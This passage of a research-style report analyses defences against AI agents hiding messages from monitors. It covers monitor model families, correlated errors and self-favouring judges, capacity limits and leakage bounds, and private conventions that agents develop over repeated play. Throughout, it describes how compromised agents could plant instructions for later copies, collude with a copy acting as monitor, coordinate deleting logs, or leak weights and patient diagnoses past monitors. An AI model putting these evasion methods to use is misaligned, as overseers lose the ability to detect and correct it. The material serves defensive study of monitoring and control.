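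Using models from different families is most useful against a plan that depends on another copy of the same model. Shirnin and Kudelya give the example of a compromised agent that hides instructions in code or documentation for a later instance to find. If the agent can't leave a key behind, it has to rely on the later instance making the same choices. An operator can make this less likely to work by having a model from another family handle the material next.

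Using models from different families helps much less if both agents hold the same access token, can look up a public key or can complete a key exchange, because none of these requires similar models. An agent could also write its instructions plainly enough for any capable model to follow, but then a monitor could read them too.

### What a mixed fleet costs

Every extra model takes up memory. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 60 gigabytes for its weights at two bytes per weight, so keeping three such models loaded takes about 180 gigabytes. Splitting the traffic between them also makes the batches smaller, which uses the chips less efficiently. An operator that pays by the token for hosted models doesn't have to provide the memory but may lose volume discounts.

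Models with different weights can't reuse each other's cached calculations. If ten agents need the same briefing and are allowed to share a cache, the system processes it once if they all use one model, but five times if they use models from five families. The extra processing is smaller if the operator already keeps separate caches for security.

Models of similar size can differ in ability. In the letter-counting experiment, the Qwen model with 35 billion parameters answered 27.3% of questions correctly before any extra training, while the Nemotron model with 30 billion answered 9.8% correctly. One weak model can lower a whole team's success rate. If a task passes through three agents that each succeed 95% of the time, the team succeeds about 86% of the time. If one of the three succeeds only 80% of the time, the team's success rate falls to about 72%.

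The operator also has to adapt its prompts and repeat its safety tests for each model. Four families make ten possible pairings, counting pairs of the same model, and a problem might appear in only one of them.

Mixing models could, however, help agents divide up work. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, copies of one model often chose the same action when they needed to choose different ones, because they reasoned alike and had nothing to break the tie. The study didn't test pairs of models from different families.

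Buying models from several suppliers also exposes the operator's data to more companies, each of which can change or withdraw its model. If a supplier keeps its weights private, the operator cannot replay the model's replies on its own trusted machine. The operator could therefore lose a strong check against compromised servers in exchange for a weaker defence against collusion between agents.

Models from different suppliers can still share an origin. One company's model may be a fine-tuned version of another's open-weight model, and many developers train on the same public text. Feng and colleagues also point out that language models increasingly write the training data for other models. An operator should ask each supplier which base model it used and where its synthetic training data came from. The operator can also measure how similar two models are by giving both the same few hundred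 arbitrary choices and counting how often their answers match.

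## Should the monitor come from a different model family?

The monitor is often a language model too, and the best family for it depends on its job. A monitor that recomputes the sender's token probabilities needs the sender's own weights. One that judges whether a message discloses something can come from another family, which is probably safer if the model is equally capable. Neither kind of monitor can detect a secure steganographic scheme without the key.

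### The case for each

A monitor from a different family shares fewer of the agents' habits. If training has made the agents likely to use an odd phrase, a monitor with the same training may not flag it. Models also tend to give higher scores to answers that resemble their own.

A more serious worry is that a monitor that is a copy of the agent might help it. If the agent hides messages because of a goal it acquired in training, the copy probably has that goal too. Copies also tend to make the same unprompted choices, so the agent might be able to signal to its monitor the way it signals to another agent.

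This similarity is also a reason to choose a monitor from the same family. A monitor with the sender's weights can calculate exactly how likely each word was. It may also recognise a convention that models in that family tend to adopt but models from other families can't interpret.

### Calculating probabilities and judging meaning

In the earlier example of a careless sender, an honest writer would use "big" 60% of the time, but the sender uses it 50% of the time. Over 1,000 such choices, a monitor with the sender's weights predicts about 600 uses of "big" and counts about 500, so it can easily detect the discrepancy.

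Now suppose the monitor comes from another family and would use each word half the time. It predicts 500 uses of "big". The altered text has 500, so it looks normal, while an honest sender's text, with 600, would look suspicious.

The outsider can correct this by studying samples of the sender's honest writing, but samples mostly reveal averages, and the right probability changes with every prompt and sentence. Replay verification needs the sender's weights because they give the probability of each particular word. Another model from the same family isn't enough, because a smaller or newer version assigns different probabilities.

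As with replay verification, having the sender's weights doesn't help if those weights produce the hidden message. The operator then needs a trusted earlier version of the model. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) compared models trained to hide 32-bit secrets with their unmodified originals. It used probes, which are simple statistical models that test for traces of information in a model's internal activity. At least one of two types of probe flagged every model from the first stage of the study. A monitor with access only to text can't make this comparison.

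A monitor can judge a message's meaning without the sender's probabilities. To decide whether a supplier recommendation reveals a confidential price, for example, it needs to interpret the message and the confidentiality rule.

| Monitor's job | What it needs | Which model to use |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the sender's probabilities | The sender's exact weights | The same model |
| Look for changes inside a suspect model | The weights of the suspect model and a trusted version | The same model and its trusted version |
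| Judge whether a message discloses something | Ability, context and the relevant rules | A different family, if equally capable |
| Decode a message with a key the operator has obtained | The key and the method | Either, for some schemes |

The last row reflects the result from Fleshman that receivers with the key could recover every message even if they came from another family.

### Why neither monitor can detect a secure scheme

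If a scheme is secure, a monitor without the key cannot detect the hidden message, whichever model family the monitor comes from. In the original two-word example, even a monitor with the sender's exact weights could confirm only that "big" was as likely as it should have been.

*Provably Secure Covert Messaging Using Image-based Diffusion Processes* (Bauer, Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) proves that images can also be altered so that no efficient observer can distinguish them from ordinary ones, whatever model the observer uses.

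The secret that the monitor lacks can also be experience, such as the receiver's history with the sender in *Despite Instructions*. In the most successful games, the monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as both agents, but without that history it approved every final message.

That experiment also hints that the monitor may favour its own model family. Sol, the monitor throughout, let through 94% to 100% of the final messages from three GPT-5.6 models, compared with 80% from Claude Opus 5 and 10% from Claude Sonnet 5. But each sender wrote its own messages, so more of Claude's may have deserved rejection.

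Watching what the receiver does can reveal more than reading the messages. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) compares how useful a message is to the receiver and to a "sentinel", a trusted model that has similar abilities but doesn't know the code. If the receiver makes much better decisions than the sentinel from the same message, it probably contains something the sentinel can't read.

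In one experiment, the sentinel learnt to predict loan decisions from 1,500 ordinary summaries. It was right 68.2% of the time on new summaries, close to the maximum of about 70% that the data allowed. The gap in performance between the receiver and the sentinel revealed all the hidden codes. Comparing the two can work even when the text itself shows no sign of a code, but the operator has to know which decisions the receiver makes and how good they are.

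### How often different models make the same mistakes

A monitor from a second model family is most useful if it detects what the first family misses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They left out questions that either model answered correctly because two good models will often agree by both being right.

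| Collection of test results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

After allowing for other factors, models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Sharing an architecture added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face, where that information was available.

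Two models' accuracy could affect how similar their mistakes are more than whether the same company made them. According to the researchers' statistical model, when two HELM models both get a question wrong, they agree on the wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average than if both are average. An operator that wants a capable monitor from another family will therefore tend to pick one whose mistakes resemble the agents'.

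Choosing a monitor from a different company doesn't guarantee a different model either. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between a Google model and a Writer model, but found that the two gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also takes the models' confidence into account:

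$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models give the same answer if each picks at random according to its own probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated models as accurate as these two. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than that, and higher scores mean they make more similar mistakes.

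For example, suppose two models each give the correct answer an average probability of 0.8, and every question has four options. Unrelated models would both be right with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ and would agree on a wrong answer with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 / 3 \approx 0.013$. Expected agreement is therefore about 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.75, the score is about 0.28.

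Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Later studies found strong similarities between models in other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between people is typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

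A short calculation shows why this matters for monitoring. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of violations. If their misses are independent, only 4% of violations get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.77, the figure is

$$0.2^2 + 0.77 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 \approx 0.163$$

The second monitor then cuts the share of missed violations only from 20% to about 16%. But these studies didn't test how well monitors detect hidden messages, so the correlation between real monitors could be quite different.

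### Leniency towards similar models

Goel and colleagues also tested whether models favour answers from models similar to themselves. Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured similarity separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

The correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the model it was scoring averaged 0.84. This was partly because more accurate models deserved higher scores and also resembled the judges more. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

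In one case, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice questions, getting 51% right against the small Qwen model's 41%. The bias wasn't limited to the judge's own family, so choosing a monitor from another supplier removes only part of it. Goel and colleagues caution that they established only a correlation.

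Kim and colleagues explain that such a bias can arise when a judge marks another model's wrong answer correct because it would have given the same answer. They found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company or with the same architecture.

It can also matter whether a model judges an action in the same conversation where it acted. In tests of ten models, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models judged their own actions more leniently there than in a new conversation. A model rating its own code scored a working patch above a faulty one 99% of the time in a new conversation, but only 89% of the time when it gave the rating in the same reply as the code. In one experiment, the bias made a monitor five times more likely to approve code containing a flaw that a malicious instruction had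 asked for.

Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias was also much weaker when a model rated another model's work. An operator can avoid most of the bias by showing the action to the monitor in a new conversation, even if the monitor is the same model that took the action.

Khullar and colleagues think this leniency is unlikely to come from scheming, so their results don't show what a copy would do if it wanted to protect the agent.

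### Experiments with hidden messages

A direct test would give the same hidden messages to two equally capable monitors, one from the sender's family and one from another. No such comparison has turned up in the research so far, though one may exist. Several experiments answer part of the question.

The closest study is *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, by Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026). They told Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash to hide short phrases in ordinary answers using a given code. In 706 of 7,200 answers, the researchers found the phrase in a form the instructions hadn't specified. Gemini wrote 675 of those answers.

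The researchers then asked all three models to decode 158 answers that used one of these improvised forms, 153 written by Gemini and five by GPT. Gemini recovered 157 phrases, GPT 19 and Claude one.

This could mean that Gemini recognised its own family's conventions, or just that it is better at decoding. When the hidden phrases followed the instructions, models from different families could read each other's messages about equally well. GPT recovered 43 of 45 phrases that Claude had hidden, and Claude itself recovered 41.

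Part of an outsider's difficulty is finding the convention. On a separate set of 72 answers by Gemini, Claude recovered 5 phrases with the original instructions and 57 when told where and how to look. GPT improved from 16 to 30.

The decoders knew that each answer contained a message. In another experiment, Tailor and colleagues had each of six models rate how suspicious its own answers looked, without telling it the code. In 8 of the 48 combinations of model and code, the model generally rated answers with hidden messages as less suspicious than honest ones.

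The contrast is clearest with Gemini, which recovered all 400 messages hidden with one code when it knew the code. When it monitored the same kind of answers without the code, it rated their suspiciousness at 0.47 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.47 for honest answers. The honest answers responded to different prompts, which may explain some of the gap. Still, having the same weights didn't make up for not knowing the code.

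In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) used a small Gemma model and a small Qwen model to examine text written by larger Qwen and Mistral models. This could have tested whether the Qwen monitor was better at spotting hidden messages from a Qwen sender, but the detector combined both monitors' scores, so its overall results don't show this.

The detector's performance varied widely with the hiding method. It rated a random altered text as more suspicious than a random honest one 98.6% of the time for one method, but 72.5% for another. A comparison of monitor families would therefore have to cover several methods.

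In *When Do Covert Channels Emerge?*, Ge-Wang, Nagar and Yang tested monitors with different kinds of access on three collections of images. Monitors given only the pixels did little better than guessing, while those given a reference for comparison were almost perfect. An operator may therefore gain more by giving its monitor better information than by switching to a different model family.

### What a monitor from another family costs

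If the agents run on the best available model, requiring a monitor from a different family means using a weaker one. Suppose the best model would catch 90% of disclosures and the best alternative 80%. The alternative would miss twice as many, though the best model could lose that advantage if it is lenient towards its own family. Kim and colleagues also found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge can't recognise a correct answer when its own answer is wrong. A weaker monitor might similarly flag sound work that it can't assess correctly.

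Asking the agent's own model a follow-up question is quick, because the server has already processed the conversation. If the transcript is 20,000 tokens and the question is 200, the server has to process only the 200 new tokens, whereas a model from another family has to process all 20,200. The operator can avoid this delay by checking messages after delivery, but by then the receiver has read them.

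If a second supplier hosts the monitor, it receives the agents' messages and any confidential files the monitor needs to judge them. Contracts can limit what the supplier does with this material, but the material still leaves the operator's control. An operator can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but that requires extra hardware and the monitor may be less capable.

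A monitor may mistake an unfamiliar style for a hidden message. In the loan experiment, the sentinel had learnt from short, bulleted summaries, but one set of summaries with hidden codes was long and full of cautious wording. A sentinel could do worse on such text just because of its style, which would make the receiver's advantage look larger than it is.

Making the monitor less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more messages through. Dimgba and Williams tested two settings on 104 honest answers and 104 answers containing the kind of hidden message that was harder to detect:

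| Setting | Honest answers flagged | Hidden messages disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit on false alarms | 1 of 104 | 1 of 104 |
| More sensitive | 35 of 104 | 72 of 104 |

If one answer in 10,000 contains a hidden message, the sensitive setting would flag about 3,400 honest answers for every hidden message in the traffic and still miss some of those messages. Even the strict setting would flag about 100 honest answers per hidden message.

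To reduce false alarms caused by style, an operator can calibrate the monitor on text from the agents' own model, covering the tasks the agents do. As with replay verification, the calibration text must be free of hidden messages, and the operator must recalibrate after changing the agents' model or giving them a new kind of work.

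## How much harm can the remaining hidden bits do?

Most of the defences so far leave some hidden bits. Replay verification leaves about 10 in a 500-token reply, and a fixed format leaves a small fraction of a bit per message. Ten bits are a negligible part of a model's weights, but a single bit can reveal whether a patient has a disease.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The idea of limiting a leak that nobody can close goes back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973). It describes a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program won't pass the data to the program's owner. The program could leave the data in a file, signal it by slowing the computer down, or encode it in the bill for its services, which the owner has to receive.

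Lampson's full solution was to have the customer determine everything that leaves the program. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from published prices, and the program's owner could only accept or reject it. Enforcing this for every channel can take a lot of resources, so he suggested limiting each channel's capacity instead if the customer could accept some leakage. He estimated that restricting the form of bills would reduce the leakage through them to "a few bits or tens of bits".

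Reducing hidden capacity can also slow honest use. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, analysed a database in which every user with a copy of the data must agree to an update, so one of them can signal by refusing. The system can obscure the signal by making users refuse at random. With 15 users who each refuse 10% of the time, their formulas give a hidden capacity of about 0.15 bits per attempt instead of 1, but an honest update takes nearly five attempts on average. If each user refuses 20% of the time, the capacity falls to 0.03 bits and an honest update takes an average of 28 attempts.

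### How a small leak can do great harm

Schroeder de Witt agrees that a capacity limit restricts how much information gets out. He argues that it may not restrict the harm if the sender and receiver are strategic, meaning that they reason about the effects of what they send. His argument has five steps:

1. Some capacity remains. Nobody can fully specify how a trained agent will behave, so nobody can certify that it has no hidden channel, and reducing the capacity to zero would make the agent useless.
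2. Some confidential records contain a short fact that accounts for most of the possible harm, such as whether a person is likely to default on a loan.
3. Both agents recognise that this fact is the important one without having to discuss it.
4. The sender therefore only has to transmit the answer, which may take a single bit.
5. A strategic sender will use whatever capacity it has for that answer.

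Suppose a medical record contains 10,000 bits, one of which is the diagnosis. A faulty program that leaks ten of these bits at random has a 0.1% chance of revealing the diagnosis. An agent that deliberately picks the diagnosis reveals it every time and needs to leak only one bit.

The agents save few bits by agreeing about what matters. If they shared only a numbering of 1,000 facts, the sender would need about ten more bits to identify the fact it meant, or roughly one more reply under replay verification. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether a short, damaging fact exists and whether the sender wants to reveal it.

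Schroeder de Witt considers the objection that this is just compression, with common knowledge as the codebook. He agrees, but replies that the danger comes from choosing what to compress according to the damage it will do. A bit can also coordinate actions without revealing a fact. If two agents would each delete their logs only if the other did so at the same time, one bit is enough to signal when.

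### A terabyte of weights and a diagnosis

A simple inequality shows how much a limited leak can help someone guess a secret. Suppose a defence leaves the sender $N$ possible messages, and the receiver's best guess at the secret would be right with probability $p_{\max}$ before reading anything. For any one message, the chance that it arrives *and* the receiver then guesses correctly is at most $p_{\max}$. Adding up over all the messages gives

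$$\Pr[\text{correct guess}] \le N\,p_{\max} = 2^{\ell}\,p_{\max}$$

where $\ell = \log_2 N$ is the number of hidden bits. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, use this factor as a general definition: a leak of $\ell$ bits can multiply the chance of guessing any function of the secret by at most $2^{\ell}$.

| Secret | Chance of guessing it with no leak | Highest possible chance after 1 bit | Highest possible chance after 10 bits |
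|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no fact, both answers equally likely | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A random four-digit PIN | 0.01% | 0.02% | About 10% |
| A 128-bit key | $2^{-128}$ | $2^{-127}$ | $2^{-118}$ |
| A terabyte of random data | $2^{-8{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ | Practically unchanged | Practically unchanged |

A capacity limit can therefore protect weights well. But a thief can compress the weights first, because they aren't random data. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) estimates that compression can shorten the theft by several orders of magnitude. At 0.02 hidden bits per token, the service in the earlier example would take more than four years to leak a terabyte. If the thief could shrink the weights a hundredfold, the leak would take 16 days. An operator should therefore base its limit on the size of the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief.

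The same limit does not protect the yes-or-no fact. For a rare disease, even the guessing measure understates the problem. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, always guessing "no" is right 99% of the time, so a leaked bit raises the receiver's average accuracy by only one percentage point. But if a patient has the disease, the receiver goes from thinking it 1% likely to being certain.

Other averages can mislead a defender too. Issa and colleagues discuss an example that compares two leaks. For a 128-bit key, one leak reveals the whole key an eighth of the time and otherwise almost nothing, while the other always reveals the first 17 bits. The second looks slightly worse by the usual average measure, at 17 bits against about 16.2. But the first gives the receiver at least a one-in-eight chance of guessing the whole key correctly, while the second gives a chance of only $2^{-111}$.

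### When a capacity limit is enough

According to Schroeder de Witt, limiting capacity limits harm only if the defender can establish at least one of three conditions. The table applies these conditions to weight theft through a compromised server and to one agent's attempt to reveal a diagnosis to another.

| Condition | Weights | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The sender isn't strategic | No, the attacker chooses what to steal | No |
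| Sender and receiver can't single out a harmful fact together | No, the attacker can instruct both ends | Probably not, since a diagnosis is obviously sensitive |
| The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact | Yes, if the limit holds for long enough | No, since one reply can carry 10 bits |

The capacity condition is very strict for short facts. A disease that affects 1% of patients has an entropy of only 0.08 bits per patient. At 0.02 hidden bits per token, the agent could send that much in four tokens. Identifying every affected patient in a group of 1,000 takes about 81 bits on average, which would fit in nine replies.

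Even keeping the channel's capacity below the entropy of the harmful fact may not be enough. In an earlier example, a receiver that misread one word in ten got about 0.53 bits from each word, well below the one bit of entropy in an evenly balanced diagnosis. That receiver would still get the diagnosis right 90% of the time. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges elsewhere in his paper that the channel would have to carry almost no information about the harmful fact.

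A fixed format can come close to this. In the routing experiment by Pandey and colleagues, no receiver restricted to the standard messages could have been right about the private bit more than 51.4% of the time. That limit applies to a single message, so it would protect less if an agent sent dozens about the same patient.

### Leaks that need no key, seed or common weights

In the two-word example, a key made the hidden bits look random. A secret that the monitor can't predict may look random without a key. The receiver then needs only a rule for reading the message, and it doesn't matter if the monitor knows the rule too.

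Pandey and colleagues studied what a passive audit can establish about such leaks. They call everything the sender knows its private state $S$, and divide it into $R$, the part the task requires, and $N$, the rest. The sender writes a message $Z$. The *message law* is how often each message occurs, and the *task law* is how often each combination of $R$ and $Z$ occurs. Leakage is the mutual information $I(S;Z)$, the average number of bits the message reveals about the private state, including those the task requires it to reveal.

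In their worked example, a sender reports one of 16 equally likely routes, which takes 4 bits. The sender also knows a yes-or-no fact that the receiver doesn't need, with both answers equally likely. Each message contains a detail with two possible values. An honest sender picks the value at random, while a dishonest one sets it according to the private fact. Both senders report every route correctly and use every message equally often, but the dishonest sender's messages carry 5 bits.

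| What the auditor knows exactly | Leakage that would fit |
|---|---|
| How often each message occurs | Anything from 0 to 5 bits |
| How often each message occurs with each true route | Anything from 4 to 5 bits |
| How often each message occurs with each complete private record | One exact figure |

More generally, if the sender matches the honest task law, the leakage can take any value in the range

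$$I(R;Z) \;\le\; I(S;Z) \;\le\; I(R;Z) + C$$

where $C$ is the most that the messages could reveal about $N$ without changing the task law. In the example, $C$ is 1 bit. Collecting more messages doesn't narrow the range, because the auditor already knows the frequencies exactly. Watching the receiver's actions doesn't help either if the receiver always responds to a given message in the same way.

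An auditor who knows the private facts can quickly spot the dishonest sender, because an honest sender's random detail would match the fact ten times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. An operator could run this test by giving the agent records whose contents the operator already knows, though an agent that recognised the test might behave honestly until it ended.

One fresh key bit per message defeats even this test. If the sender combines the private fact with a random bit that only the receiver knows, as in the two-word example, the detail matches the fact only half the time. An auditor with every private record would then measure 4 bits of leakage, while the receiver would learn 5:

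$$I(S;Z) = 4 \qquad\text{but}\qquad I(S;Z,K) = 5$$

where $K$ is the key bit. Denying agents a shared key doesn't stop them from leaking short facts, but it does preserve the operator's ability to catch them with known records.

Honest agents also leak. Pandey and colleagues told their small Qwen model not to disclose certain administrative details, but 18.8% of its honest messages stated at least one. Making honest agents more discreet, however, can make dishonest ones harder to detect. For one kind of dishonest sender, Pandey and colleagues proved that, in a balanced case, the detectable change in its messages is proportional to how much honest messages already reveal about the secret.

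The ranges describe one round of communication by a sender with complete freedom over its messages, and a real agent may not be able to reach the upper end. Repeatedly sending a lasting fact would make a sender easier to notice, but the sender could send it once and behave honestly afterwards.

An operator can also test for leaks by posing as one of the agents. Schroeder de Witt warns that this stops working once the agents can authenticate each other, because authentication that blocks impostors also blocks the operator.

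### Denying agents the chance to develop a convention

*Despite Instructions* found that agents can develop a private convention through repeated interaction, without a key or an agreed code. An operator could try to prevent this by limiting the agents' memory, feedback or number of rounds. In the experiments below, two GPT-5.6 Sol agents communicated by choosing from four fixed sentences, and guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

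| Condition | Receiver's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both agents keep their memory for 24 rounds | 94.7% |
| The sender's memory is cleared every round | 38.8% |
| The receiver's memory is cleared every round | 24.7% |
| **Separate experiment on feedback** | |
| After 8 rounds with feedback | 53.8% |
| After 16 more rounds without feedback | 58.1% |
| After 16 more rounds with feedback | 87.5% |

When feedback stopped after eight rounds, the receiver was still right about twice as often as it would have been by guessing. The convention mostly stayed at the level it had reached before feedback stopped, so an operator should withhold feedback from the start. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the sender and Sol as the receiver, accuracy stayed at 25% when the agents never got feedback, compared with 64.7% when they did.

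Paraphrasing messages also works less well if the agents can adapt to it. When the agents wrote their own messages and a separate model began paraphrasing them after 60 rounds, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%. In three games with paraphrasing from the first round, the agents still reached between 75% and 87.5%. The paraphraser also introduced mistakes in 45 of 160 messages, saying that somebody was actively reviewing logs that were only available or awaiting review.

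These restrictions remove things agents need for ordinary work. Lampson required a confined program to remember nothing between calls, a rule that most systems in 1973 could easily enforce. An agent without memory needs a new briefing for every task and can repeat a mistake that its partner has already corrected.

Without feedback, an agent can't tell whether its work succeeded. Moskowitz and Kang describe a payroll system that withholds acknowledgements to close a hidden channel. One part of the system sends a request to pay an employee and then resets the employee's weekly hours, without knowing whether the request arrived. If the request gets lost, the record of the hours may be lost too.

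An operator can't always withhold feedback, because an agent that blocks a network connection may be able to see that an attack has stopped. The operator could instead report results only as totals over many tasks, which would make it harder to connect a particular wording with success. The operator could also reserve the strictest limits for agents that work together across a confidentiality boundary.

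### Leaks that are harmless or too slow

Many leaks do no damage because the receiver already knows the fact, can't use it or learns it too late. Schroeder de Witt agrees that ordinary capacity limits work where the harm is spread over many bits. But a short message may still get through quickly when the average rate is low.

Moskowitz and Kang illustrate this with a channel on which each bit takes twice as long to send as the one before. Its long-run capacity is zero, but the first four bits arrive within 15 units of time. They therefore propose a "small message criterion" based on how many bits an attacker needs, how quickly and how accurately.

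Suppose an agent knows a company's sealed bid, stored as a 30-bit number, and can send only 20 hidden bits before the auction closes. The limit doesn't protect the bid much, because its first 20 bits give its value to within about a millionth of the possible range. If the secret were a 128-bit encryption key, sending 20 of its bits would leave $2^{108}$ possibilities, far too many to try.

Slowing the leak is also impractical when the hidden message is a yes-or-no fact, which takes only one bit to send. At 0.02 hidden bits per token, an operator would have to limit the agent to 50 tokens a week to keep the leak to at most one bit a week.

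### Limiting what the sender knows or what the receiver can do

An agent can't leak a fact that it neither knows nor can infer. Lampson advised giving a program access only to the data it needs. A hospital could give a booking agent the length of each appointment and the equipment required, but not the patient's medical record. An unusual combination of length and equipment might still reveal the diagnosis, so somebody has to check what the remaining data implies.

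This suits routine tasks better than open-ended ones. An agent that investigates a fault or advises a doctor is useful partly because nobody knows in advance which facts will matter. If it must request each document separately, the work takes longer and the operator has to judge every request.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes a layered design in which the most capable models only answer questions, under a strict limit on bits, and a less capable model writes the full text for users. This could help protect the capable models' weights, because very little data would leave the servers that hold them. It wouldn't protect a patient's diagnosis that those models can see, because a single yes-or-no answer can reveal it.

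Schroeder de Witt recommends limiting outcomes as well as information. A designer should ask what the agents could do together using any signal that gets through, and how bad the result could be. For example, if an agent can make at most 50 payments a day of no more than 100 dollars each, it can't lose more than 5,000 dollars a day, however many hidden bits it receives.

An operator can also prevent a hidden fact from affecting a decision. An insurer could have a fixed program calculate each premium from the application form alone, so an agent that learnt of a diagnosis couldn't use it to raise the price. The insurer would lose the agent's judgement in unusual cases. Requiring a person to approve irreversible actions keeps more flexibility but takes staff time and delays urgent work.

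Limits on the receiver work only if the operator controls the receiver. If the receiver is an outsider, or can pass the fact to one, the operator can't control what happens next. Watching for the consequences helps only if they appear early enough for somebody to prevent the harm.
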